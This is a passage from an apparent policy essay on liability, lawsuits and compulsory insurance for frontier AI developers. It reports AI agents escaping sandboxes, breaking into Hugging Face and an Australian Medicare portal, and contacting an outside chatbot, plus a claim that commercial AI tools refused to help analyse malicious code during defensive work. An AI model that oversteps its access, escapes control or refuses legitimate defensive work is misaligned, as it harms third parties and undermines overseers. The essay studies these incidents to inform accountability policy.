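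The weakness of this reply is that a developer does not collect all the benefits of its model. In the table, strict liability stops a release that would earn $4 billion after testing and cause $5 billion of expected harm. If customers and the public would gain another $3 billion that the developer could not charge for, the release would be worth $2 billion to society, but strict liability would still stop it. Nobody knows whether these uncollected benefits are larger than the harms that escape liability. Weil's reply holds better for a company that leads the race and can set its own prices than for one that has to match a rival's prices.

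#### Openness

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot take them back or monitor what people do with them. Strict liability for every later use might end such releases. Hugging Face benefited from one in July, when it tried to analyse the attack. Jacobs reports that commercial AI tools refused to process the malicious code, so the company used an open model, GLM 5.2, on its own computers.

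Open models can also speed up the race. Weil's example is Meta's release of Llama 3.1, which plausibly helped other companies catch up with the leaders. That could push the leaders to rush out their own products, but someone hurt by one of those products could not plausibly sue Meta. Liability would therefore discourage open release because of the risk of misuse, but not because of its effect on racing, which may be the larger risk.

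Liability could also discourage companies from being open about accidents, because disclosing an incident gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. California's lawsuit, for instance, draws on OpenAI's own reports. Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic and think that good records of safety work reduce a careful company's liability. This is probably true under negligence, where the company can use the records to show that it took care, but they matter much less under strict liability.

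#### Whether fault rules are enough

Negligence requires the victim to prove fault, so secrecy helps the company. Defenders of negligence can say that courts already have the tools to punish a rushed release. The tugboat case lets a judge look past industry custom, and the evidence against OpenAI suggests that a determined plaintiff can find signs of carelessness. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) answers that most victims "can't prove what they can't see", since design and safety decisions happen inside a few closed companies. Even California's attorney general complains that OpenAI has refused to give him details of its incidents.

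Negligence also has an advantage that its defenders rarely mention, which Shavell described in 1986. A company that cannot pay for the whole disaster may take more care under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose the developer in the table owns only $300 billion. Under strict liability it now expects to pay $3 billion if it releases immediately and $1.5 billion if it tests first. Since the test costs $2 billion in profit, the developer skips it. Under negligence, a developer that tests pays nothing, so the test saves it $3 billion and the developer runs it. This favours fault rules for catastrophes, but only if the court would find a developer negligent for skipping a test that its rivals also skip.

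A state could apply strict liability and also punish carelessness, for example by fining a developer that skips a required test. Weil lists races in which the winner takes nearly all among the problems that liability may not solve, and he warns that some developers might move to countries with weaker rules. They would still be liable for harm in a country with strict liability, but that country's courts might not be able to collect damages.

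### Trout's capped and exclusive liability

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes limited strict liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The law might define these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, or a threat such as a biological weapon. The developer alone would be liable, whether or not it was at fault, up to a legal cap. Trout borrows this structure from nuclear power and would require developers to insure against the liability.

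Trout argues that a liability cap need not favor developers, because a company already can't pay more than it owns. If the law sets the cap well above that amount and requires the company to insure up to it, the company pays more after a disaster than it would under unlimited liability with no insurance. He thinks premiums would be prohibitive without a cap.

He also argues that raising the cap much above, say, $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful and would only lower their level of activity. For somebody who worries about racing, this is a strange reason to stop at $200 billion, since less activity means fewer or later releases. The cap may also reduce care. With a $200 billion limit, the developer in the table would make an expected $4 billion by releasing now and $3 billion by testing first, so it would skip the test. If the test cost only $0.5 billion in profit,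 the developer would run it. A cap of this size therefore gives developers a reason to take cheap precautions but does little to make them accept an expensive delay.

Exclusive liability, as Trout uses the term, means that victims could sue only the developer, not the businesses that use its model. This would reduce litigation and spare insurers from paying on several policies for the same disaster, but a business that used the model recklessly would pay nothing. Trout relies on research finding that users can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous and developers come to know much more about them than users do. This reasoning applies better to an agent that breaks out of a sandbox than to a hospital that connects an unsuitable model to its equipment.

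### What legislators have proposed

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is the closest bill to Weil's rule. The institute published it in July as a model for state legislatures, so it has no legal force until a state passes it. It would make the developer of a frontier model strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage within a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

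Under the bill, a developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own or contrary to its design. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them, and they would then divide the cost. Contracts that pass this cost on to customers would be void. For five years, a developer that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later version. Businesses that merely use a model would be exempt from the new liability but not from existing law, so the bill is less exclusive than Trout's proposal. It does not cap liability or require insurance.

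The thresholds exclude small companies and everyday errors from the bill. A developer whose model did $900 million of damage would also face only the ordinary liability rules, as would OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that expects ten moderate accidents for every catastrophe would face very little of the new liability until the catastrophe happened.

Illinois bill SB 3444 would shield AI developers from liability for catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage, or the use of AI to develop a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The shield would apply if the developer had published its safety and transparency reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness means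 knowingly ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than carelessness. A developer that published its reports but carelessly skipped a quarter of its tests would pay nothing for a catastrophe, though it could still be liable for a smaller accident. Similarly, an early draft of California's SB 813 would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage in return for certification by an approved private body.

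Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill of March 2026 would let people sue AI developers for negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). It covers psychological harm and financial loss as well as injury, and the coverage of financial loss would help a company like Hugging Face bring a claim. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", the victim would not have to show that a better one existed. A business that substantially modified a model would count as its developer.

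In September, several senators from both parties proposed civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, which they said would give those makers and users more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Grande 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). On 7 October, a House Democrat presented a draft that would make it easier for people to sue AI developers for damages (Grande 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

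Anthropic's draft federal bill relies on inspection and court orders. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes how the bill would require developers to test models, publish safety plans and admit outside evaluators. The Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion of damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A halt stops a release directly, whereas liability leaves the choice to the developer. But a halt also depends on the government seeing the danger in time, and Weil prefers liability because of that difficulty.

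### Who sued over the break-ins

Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked for a complete public record of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. iXBT's *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026) summarises an interview in which he said that his company of about 200 people lacked the resources and the desire for a long legal fight with a leading AI developer. He said talks about the computing power were going well but had not produced an agreement. A developer's expected liability cost depends on victims' willingness to sue, and even a well-known technology company with a strong claim decided not to.

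The nonprofit law group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September under the state's computer crime law, which prohibits knowingly accessing someone's computer without permission or causing such access. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit also cites a section of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, which prevents a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously. This section does not create strict liability, so the plaintiff still has to prove its claim and OpenAI can still dispute what it knew.

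That suit may be weakest on knowledge, since OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The group could answer that OpenAI knew how its models behaved and ran them anyway. The group also has to show that it was harmed itself, and it cites the staff time it spent informing regulators and the public. It wants a court order that would stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems and make the company change how it develops AI. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

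California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, which in California is something that harms a whole community or a large number of people. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed signs that its agents had already escaped. He also says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests. IBTimes UK reports that the company had made 27 of these incidents public, and that the figure of 80 does not mean 80 successful attacks. The court has not yet ruled on any of this.

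California's case against OpenAI comes unusually close to addressing racing risk. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and rapid model development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He only has to show that OpenAI acted unlawfully, whereas a scholar measuring racing risk would have to show what the company would have done without rivals.

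The money at stake may be small. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by two defendants, the total would be $400,000. The total might be much larger if the court also counted misleading statements to customers. California also wants OpenAI to return money or profits from the alleged misconduct (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*), but the profit from an experimental model with no customers is hard to identify.

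A court order that delayed new models would cost OpenAI much more than the fines. Bonta wants an order that would make the company change its practices, and Florida wants to go further. Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over harm from ChatGPT, for claims including negligence and product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The Florida Attorney General also wants Altman to be personally liable. After the break-ins, the state asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party had approved, National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports.

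A suit against OpenAI would also cost only OpenAI, although other developers have disclosed similar escapes. Suing one competitor slows it down and leaves the others a larger prize. Its rivals will slow down only if they expect to be sued as well.

Australia's case was different because the government itself was the victim. In June an OpenAI agent collecting public health data got into private files on a government portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI says it discovered this in August, and told the government in September through a general email address. The Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The agent broke no current law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards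 and criminal penalties*, and OpenAI, which has apologised, is not expected to face any consequences. The data was not sensitive, and the prime minister called the hack minor.

The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the incident. They include a new regulator and a possible crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by an AI model, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. This is a fault rule with a criminal penalty, so courts would again have to decide which steps are reasonable in an industry where everyone hurries. Companies would have to report incidents, and those that report promptly would get some protection from penalties, which would reduce the conflict between being open and avoiding liability. The government plans to introduce the legislation in parliament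 in 2027, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

### Harm before a release

OpenAI said the Medicare breach happened while it was training a model for internal use only, which did not have the same safeguards as its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Much of the law on harmful technology assumes that a company has sold something, but OpenAI had not sold this model.

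The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault, and it expressly covers software, including AI. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect in technically complex cases, which helps victims who cannot see inside a company. But a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it did not put the product on the market. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of data not used for work. Hugging Face could not claim because it is a company, and an individual harmed by a model under test would probably fail because the developer had never released it. A separate European proposal on fault-based AI liability could have helped, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025,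 as Kierans and colleagues note.

The same problem affects the American proposals that treat AI models as products. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would name frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. That would settle whether ChatGPT is a product, but it is less clear whether a model that nobody has yet sold would count. The institute's strict liability bill handles testing better, because it classes "development, training, and release" as abnormally dangerous. Some existing law is equally broad. California's statutory definition of catastrophic risk, which Counsel Stack reproduces, covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, although the statute is mainly about disclosure and gives victims no right to damages.

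Negligence and the law of public nuisance do not depend on a sale either, and California's suit uses this. Bonta compares AI with cars and toys, and says that nobody may build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards. The strongest evidence of fault may be what happened after the attack, when OpenAI could no longer easily claim that the danger was unforeseeable. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run allegedly escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, according to IBTimes UK's summary of California's account, but the run continued for two more hours before anyone stepped in.

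A liability rule that starts only at release could also lead developers to keep their strongest systems in-house for longer and use them to build the next generation, because it would make selling a model more expensive without changing the cost of running it internally. A developer that did this would look more cautious to the public because it released fewer models, but it could still race using models whose safeguards it had deliberately reduced for testing.

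## When the harm exceeds what the developer owns

A developer that owns $200 billion and causes $1 trillion of harm can pay at most a fifth of the damages, even if its victims win in court. Because the developer can work this out before the release, it also has less reason to be careful. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an injurer who owns $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm. The injurer can lose only $30,000, so they take only as much care as a $30,000 accident would justify.

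### How assets limit the incentive to take care

In Shavell's model, the injurer chooses a level of care that costs x, and more care lowers the chance of an accident, p(x). The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)H, where H is the harm an accident would do. A risk-neutral injurer whose assets, A, are less than H minimises x + p(x)A instead.

An injurer that owns $30,000 and could cause $100,000 of harm saves only 30 cents for each dollar of expected harm it prevents. It stops adding precautions when another dollar of care would prevent less than $3.33 of expected harm, although more care would benefit society as long as each extra dollar prevented more than $1 of expected harm. An injurer that owns very little takes no care.

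Limited assets also affect whether a company does something dangerous in the first place. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility might have chosen another kind of power station if it had expected to pay for those losses.

Suppose a developer worth $200 billion can give up $2 billion of profit to spend another quarter testing, which would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. Because it can't pay more than it is worth, waiting reduces its expected payment only from $2 billion to $1 billion. That saving is less than the lost profit, so it releases now, and it would do the same if the disaster were ten times larger. Under strict liability, it would wait only if it had more than $400 billion to lose, though a negligence rule could still persuade a developer worth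 somewhat less to run the test.

Limited assets weaken the incentive to take some precautions more than others. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, distinguish measures that make an accident less likely, such as a ship's radar, from measures that make it less harmful, such as lifeboats. In their example, an injurer owns 100 and has a 10% chance of causing an accident. If it neglects to limit the damage, the harm rises from 120 to 240 and the expected harm from 12 to 24, but the injurer's expected payment stays at 10 because it can pay at most 100.

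Testing an AI model before release makes a disaster less likely, while a team that can shut down a runaway agent within minutes reduces the harm if one happens. A developer that could not pay for all the harm still gains something from testing, because a disaster would cost it everything it owns. It gains nothing from the shutdown team unless the team could keep the harm below what the developer owns.

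### Which developers could pay

In 2025 Trout asked whether the leading developers could pay a $20 billion bill. He chose this amount because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. It was not an estimate of what an AI disaster would cost.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, since each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions. Smaller companies such as Mistral, which investors valued at about $6 billion, probably could not. Trout thought the bill could also bankrupt Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, unless it raised more money. He was unsure about OpenAI, which investors valued at $300 billion but which had lost an estimated $5 billion in 2024.

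He was more confident about xAI, worth $80 billion, partly because Elon Musk, who backed it, had a fortune of about $374 billion. That fortune probably shouldn't count, because shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. People harmed by xAI could reach the rest of Musk's money only if he chose to pay or a court took the unusual step of holding him responsible for the company's debts.

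Anthropic's position has changed a great deal since then. The company filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, enough to cover a $20 billion bill more than six times over. Its net loss for the first half of the year was $80.7 billion, but most of this was an accounting adjustment, and its operating loss was $0.7 billion. OpenAI's losses deepened in the second quarter, so it may still depend on investors to help it pay a large bill.

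Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). This is 16 times Trout's figure. Investors have probably raised their valuations of OpenAI and xAI since 2025 too.

The table applies these amounts to the release example under strict liability. The chance of disaster and the $2 billion cost of waiting are still invented.

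| What the developer could lose | Amount ($ billion) | Saved by waiting ($ billion) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's valuation, 2025 | 60 | 0.3 | Release now |
| xAI's valuation, 2025 | 80 | 0.4 | Release now |
| Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, June 2026 | 132 | 0.7 | Release now |
| OpenAI's valuation, 2025 | 300 | 1.5 | Release now |
| *Break-even* | *400* | *2.0* | *Either* |
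| Anthropic's valuation, May 2026 | 965 | 4.8 | Wait |
| Alphabet's market value, 2025 | Over 1,000 | 5.0 | Wait |

Anthropic's market value is above the break-even point and its cash is below it, so it would wait if it expected to lose its whole market value but not if it expected to lose only its cash. The roughly $100 billion that it hoped to raise by selling shares would bring its cash to about $230 billion, which is still below the break-even point.

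Some harms are too large by either measure. If a court valued each life at $10 million, a disaster that killed 100,000 people would cause $1 trillion in damages, and one that killed a million would cause $10 trillion. Even the $1 trillion disaster would use up all of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments and leave 87% of the damages unpaid. People close to Anthropic's listing expected the company to be worth at most $2 trillion, which is one eighth of Friedman's $16 trillion figure for the pandemic.

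### Why market value is a poor guide

A company's market value is what investors will pay for its future profits, and it can fall quickly. The Straits Times reports that some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in one week, after the company disclosed some financial details and while stock markets were falling. That drop happened without an accident, and a disaster that drove away customers and brought in regulators could cause a far larger one, just as victims were filing claims. To turn its market value into money for victims, the company would have to sell shares or borrow, and investors might refuse. Trout points out that OpenAI's backers could respond to a large bill by trying to sell their shares, which could push the company into bankruptcy.

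Much of a young developer's value also lies in its algorithms, its brand and its staff, which are hard to sell. Employees can leave, and California, where many of them work, does not enforce contracts that stop them from joining a competitor. In 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed Sam Altman. A court could seize a bankrupt developer's models, but a buyer might not pay much for a model that had just caused a catastrophe.

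Victims would also have to compete with other creditors. Secured lenders, which hold a claim on particular assets such as a data centre, usually get paid from those assets first. If a developer had borrowed $40 billion against $50 billion worth of chips, only $10 billion of the chips' value would remain for everybody else. This can encourage a company to borrow more, because victims can't reach the money it owes to secured lenders.

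Suppliers without such a claim would normally share what was left with the victims. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic failed and its suppliers claimed that whole amount alongside victims who had lost $1 trillion, the victims would receive 56% of what remained. If that was the $132 billion of cash and investments, they would get about $73 billion, or 7 cents for each dollar of harm. The suppliers would probably claim less than $800 billion, because they could sell their computing power to someone else.

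A rich company can also put dangerous work in a subsidiary that owns very little. The subsidiary could rent its computers from the parent and hand over its profits each year. If it caused a disaster, the parent would normally lose only its investment in the subsidiary. Courts sometimes make a parent pay, and Shavell lists this among the possible remedies, but victims cannot count on it. So the wealth of a company like Alphabet does not guarantee that its AI division would act as if it had to pay for all the harm it caused.

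### Owners can lose more than the company's assets

Shavell's model counts only what the injurer owns today. A bankrupt company's owners also lose the profits that it would have made later. Trout takes this point from a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a firm that mainly fears being bankrupted by an accident may take even more care than a firm that could pay in full. (A firm that mainly fears running out of money because of poor sales takes less care, which matters for start-ups.)

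Owners may also care about control, which bankruptcy could take away. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a share that will give them 50.1% of the votes after the listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026). Founders who want to decide how the technology develops may care more about losing those votes than about losing money.

A collapse in a developer's market value leaves victims less to collect, but the prospect of it can still deter the owners. Suppose a disaster would cut a developer's value from $1.5 trillion to $300 billion before any court ruled, and damages would take the rest. The owners would lose the full $1.5 trillion. A delay that halved a 1% chance of the disaster would be worth $7.5 billion to them, so they would accept it if it cost $2 billion. They would even accept it at some costs above $5 billion, the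 expected harm to outsiders that it would prevent.

A valuable developer has a strong reason to be careful, but only if its owners expect a disaster to ruin the company. The company might survive if nobody could trace the harm to its model, or if the harm fell on outsiders and its customers remained satisfied. Its owners might also expect a government rescue because, as Trout points out, governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail.

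A higher valuation doesn't necessarily make a developer more cautious, because delay may also cost a more valuable company more. Suppose waiting a quarter would halve a 1% chance of a disaster that would wipe out the developer's entire value. Waiting is then worth 0.5% of that value, or $7.5 billion for a company valued at $1.5 trillion. If falling a quarter behind its rivals took 1% off the company's value, waiting would cost $15 billion, so the developer would release now. The same percentages would lead a $60 billion company to the same decision. Anthropic's growth since 2025 has given its owners more to lose in a disaster, but part of that value comes from the profits they hope to earn by staying ahead.

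Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest describe another reason, unrelated to future profits, why a company that cannot pay for all the harm it causes may take too much care. Money the company spends on preventing an accident is no longer available to compensate victims if the accident happens anyway, so the victims bear part of the cost of prevention. When the company owns nearly as much as the harm it might cause, this subsidy can lead it to spend more on prevention than is best for society.

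The subsidy is tiny when disasters are rare. If a developer spends $2 billion on a test and a 0.5% chance of disaster remains, the victims' expected contribution is $10 million. The other effect that Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest describe may matter more for AI. A company that saves money by doing nothing to limit the damage may spend some of the savings on extra prevention. A developer could then test its models unusually thoroughly and still have no good plan for stopping one that escaped.

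### A $20 billion harm and a $1 trillion harm

Trout concluded in 2025 that inability to pay was not the main reason developers take too little care, although it had been his first argument for compulsory insurance a year earlier. He now thought a $20 billion bill was too small relative to most leading developers' assets to be the main problem, and that other pressures, such as the race for market share, were at least as strong.

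He is probably right for a harm of $20 billion. If the disaster in the release example cost that much, another quarter of testing would reduce the expected damages from $200 million to $100 million. A developer that could easily pay would still release now, because waiting would cost it $2 billion. Making it richer, or forcing it to keep more cash, would not change the decision. Inability to pay would matter mainly for the smallest companies, which no longer include Anthropic.

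If a harm reached $1 trillion, even a developer with Anthropic's cash could pay only 13% of the damages, so most of the victims' losses would go uncompensated. Whether the developer would be careless depends on how much its owners expected to lose. If they thought a disaster would destroy a company worth $1.5 trillion, they would have more at stake than the victims. If they kept the dangerous work in a subsidiary, or expected the government to save them, they might have very little at stake. Trout's $20 billion test can't show whether a developer would be careless, because he based the amount on what insurers can cover. If the harm were $16 trillion, even owners who expected to lose all $1.5 trillion would have only about 9% as much at stake as everyone else.

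### When the disaster destroys the developer too

Suppose a developer is worth V before a disaster and R after it, before anyone has sued. The disaster itself has cost the owners V − R. If the harm is larger than R, damages take the rest, so the owners lose V in total, and liability accounts for only R of that loss.

For example, a developer worth $200 billion could halve a 1% chance of disaster by delaying a release, at a cost of $2 billion. If the disaster would reduce the company's value to $150 billion, the delay saves the owners an expected $0.25 billion without liability. With liability, they would lose everything in a disaster, so the delay saves them $1 billion. But if the disaster itself would reduce the company's value to zero, the delay saves them $1 billion with or without liability. That is less than the delay costs, so they release now, and a larger court award would not change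 their decision. Liability also adds no incentive to prevent a disaster that leaves no courts, or no one alive to sue.

The threat of its own destruction may also fail to restrain a developer that expects a rival to cause the same disaster. In Tan's model, this shared loss cancels out, and only a liability that falls on the leader alone slows the race. If the disaster leaves the leader unable to pay anything, the racing threshold falls back to its level without liability.

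## What compulsory insurance does to a developer's pace

An insurer can still pay victims after a developer has lost everything. Its own money is at stake, so it has a reason to assess the risk of disaster beforehand. An insurance mandate is a legal duty to hold a stated kind and amount of cover before carrying on an activity, as many countries require of drivers. For a frontier developer, the activity could be releasing a model. It could also be training a model or running it internally, which would extend the mandate to unreleased systems like those that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal.

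### From application to renewal

If the law required $20 billion of liability cover before a release, the developer would apply to an insurer and describe the model, its test results and its safeguards. The insurer would assess the risk, perhaps by questioning engineers or running its own tests. Insurers that already sell AI policies often run simulations to estimate how likely a model is to make errors, which amounts to an unofficial audit, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

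The insurer uses its assessment to set a premium and conditions. If it estimates a 1% chance of a disaster that would use up the whole $20 billion policy, its expected payout is $200 million, so it has to charge at least that much. The conditions might require the developer to admit inspectors, report incidents and keep certain safeguards running. If the insurer judges the risk too high, it can refuse to sell a policy.

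While the policy runs, the insurer checks that the developer keeps its promises. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let an insurer track their driving for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and those who did then became 30% safer. An AI developer is harder to track because its product changes quickly. Tracey-Lee Kus of the insurance broker Aon said in April 2026 that cyber insurers work on a 12-month cycle, according to Insurance Times. A leading developer may release several models in that time. Some AI policies cover only models the customer has declared in advance. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* treats this as a possible gap that buyers should look for, but under a mandate the same clause would make a developer apply again for each new model.

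If the model causes harm, the insurer investigates the claims and can refuse to pay if the developer broke the policy's conditions. This gives the developer a reason to keep the conditions but could leave the victims with nothing. A mandate could avoid this by making the insurer pay the victims first and then recover the money from the developer. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a legal memo, points out that a visible policy may also attract more claims, because lawyers prefer defendants that can pay. The extra claims would raise the developer's expected liability cost. Some would be weak, but others would come from victims who would otherwise have got nothing.

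At renewal, the insurer sets a new premium based on what it has learned. For car insurance, that is mostly the driver's accident record. A frontier developer could go years without a catastrophe and still be dangerous, so its insurer would have to rely on inspections and near misses.

### The premium and the refusal

An insurance mandate can slow a developer in two ways. Insurers may charge a lower premium if the developer takes more care, and they may refuse cover, which makes the release illegal.

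The premium would give the developer little reason to wait in the release example, where three more months of testing cost it $2 billion in profit and halve a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. If the premium matched the risk exactly, $20 billion of cover would cost $200 million without the extra testing and $100 million with it. The developer would save $100 million by waiting, a twentieth of the profit it would lose. The saving is small because the policy covers only 2% of the harm, so the premium reflects only 2% of the expected damage.

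Insurers charge more than the expected loss when they do not understand a risk. Insurers Trout spoke to suggested 6–10% of the amount covered for AI catastrophe policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, whereas a typical cyber policy costs 0.05–0.5%. If an insurer charged 10% on the $20 billion policy for an immediate release and 5% after the test, the developer would save $1 billion by waiting, only half of what it needs to justify the delay.

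An insurer's refusal to cover a model is a much stronger deterrent to rushing than a premium. A developer might stand to earn $6 billion by releasing now, $4 billion by testing first and nothing without a release. If no insurer will cover the untested model, the developer will run the test, even if its founders are certain the model is safe.

But the insurer has to want the test too. An insurer that cared only about expected profit would not insist on it, because the test reduces its expected payout by just $100 million. The developer would pay an extra $500 million to skip the test, and both companies would be better off. The public bears the other 98% of the harm but has no say in the deal.

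Insurers are more likely to refuse when a claim could ruin them, or when they doubt their own estimate of the risk. Trout adds that regulators make insurers keep enough capital to pay claims and step in as that capital runs down, so insurers have reason to worry about ruin well before it happens. Legislators could also write the test into the mandate. That would be more dependable, but they would then be choosing the precaution, a choice that liability and insurance were supposed to leave to people who know more.

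### How cover can make a developer careless

The memo on mandatory insurance lists several forms moral hazard could take in AI. A developer could run shallower tests, release more capable models, speed up its schedule or be slower to withdraw a model after an incident. It could also advertise its insurance policy as proof of safety, even if the insurer had done little checking.

How much insurance reduces a developer's care depends on the size of loss at which cover starts and whether the premium reflects the developer's risk. Suppose a disaster would cost $20 billion, and a $50 million test would cut its probability from 1% to 0.5%. The table shows how much two developers under strict liability would save in expected damages and premiums by running the test, in millions of dollars. Each runs the test if it saves more than $50 million.

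| Insurance | Developer that owns $5 billion | Developer that owns $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 100 |
| Cover from the first dollar, flat premium | 0 | 0 |
| Cover only above what the developer owns, flat premium | 25 | 100 |
| Cover only above what the developer owns, premium follows the risk | 100 | 100 |

Insurance that pays from the first dollar at a flat premium makes things worse, because the richer developer would have run the test uninsured and now skips it. Insurance that covers only losses above a developer's assets doesn't change its incentive to run the test. The poorer developer therefore still skips it, unless the premium also rises with the risk. According to Trout, Weil favours insurance that starts paying once the company's assets have run out.

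A policy has to state a dollar figure, though, and what a developer owns can change a lot in a year. An ordinary deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays, is easier to write into a contract. If the richer developer had to pay the first $12 billion of any loss, running the test would save it $60 million even at a flat premium, so it would run the test.

A $20 billion policy creates almost no moral hazard for a $1 trillion accident, because either developer would still lose everything it owned. Insurance is therefore most likely to make developers careless about accidents they could have paid for themselves.

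### When insurers reduce harm on balance

In a 2025 article, Trout tries to work out when insurance makes an industry safer despite moral hazard. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up. He says the company did not fund the research, but it has an interest in laws that require cover. The mandate he recommends would probably give the business to a different kind of insurer, which makes the conflict of interest less worrying than it looks.

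In his view, insurance can improve matters only if companies would otherwise take too little care. For errors such as hallucination, which customers already punish, it may just add moral hazard. Developers neglect rare disasters that harm outsiders, because of overconfidence as well as competition, so insurance has more to correct there. The company that builds the most powerful agents fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overvalued the item. If a developer puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% and its insurer puts it at 1%, the insurer's estimate prevails under a mandate.

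Trout expects insurers to put more effort into reducing losses when a few large customers buy big policies than when thousands of small customers buy small ones. Insurance insiders told him that policies above about $100 million get far more attention. He also expects more effort when the insurers are specialists and when liability rules are clear and strict. When the rules aren't, an insurer can reduce its payouts by helping its customer win in court, which prevents no accidents.

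He uses this to compare two possible mandates for AI.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use their models | The few developers at the frontier |
| Harms | Many kinds, including small errors | Named catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may leave out catastrophes | Insurers may not leave out the named catastrophes |
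| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including captives | Highly rated insurers, but no captives |

A captive is an insurer owned by the company it insures. If Google or Microsoft insured its AI work with a captive, its shareholders would still bear the loss, and no outsider would judge the risk. Trout expects the largest developers to do this under a permissive mandate. He thinks a broad, shallow mandate would do little to prevent harm, because insurers would sell small policies to many customers and exclude catastrophes.

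A different problem with the narrow mandate is that nobody currently sells the cover. Trout thinks commercial insurers would mostly stop offering it somewhere above $500 million. A $2 billion requirement would then halt frontier development for lack of insurance, which he calls "a pyrrhic victory". He would encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it insures. If they failed to agree, the government could force commercial insurers into a joint pool, which would probably charge more than a mutual.

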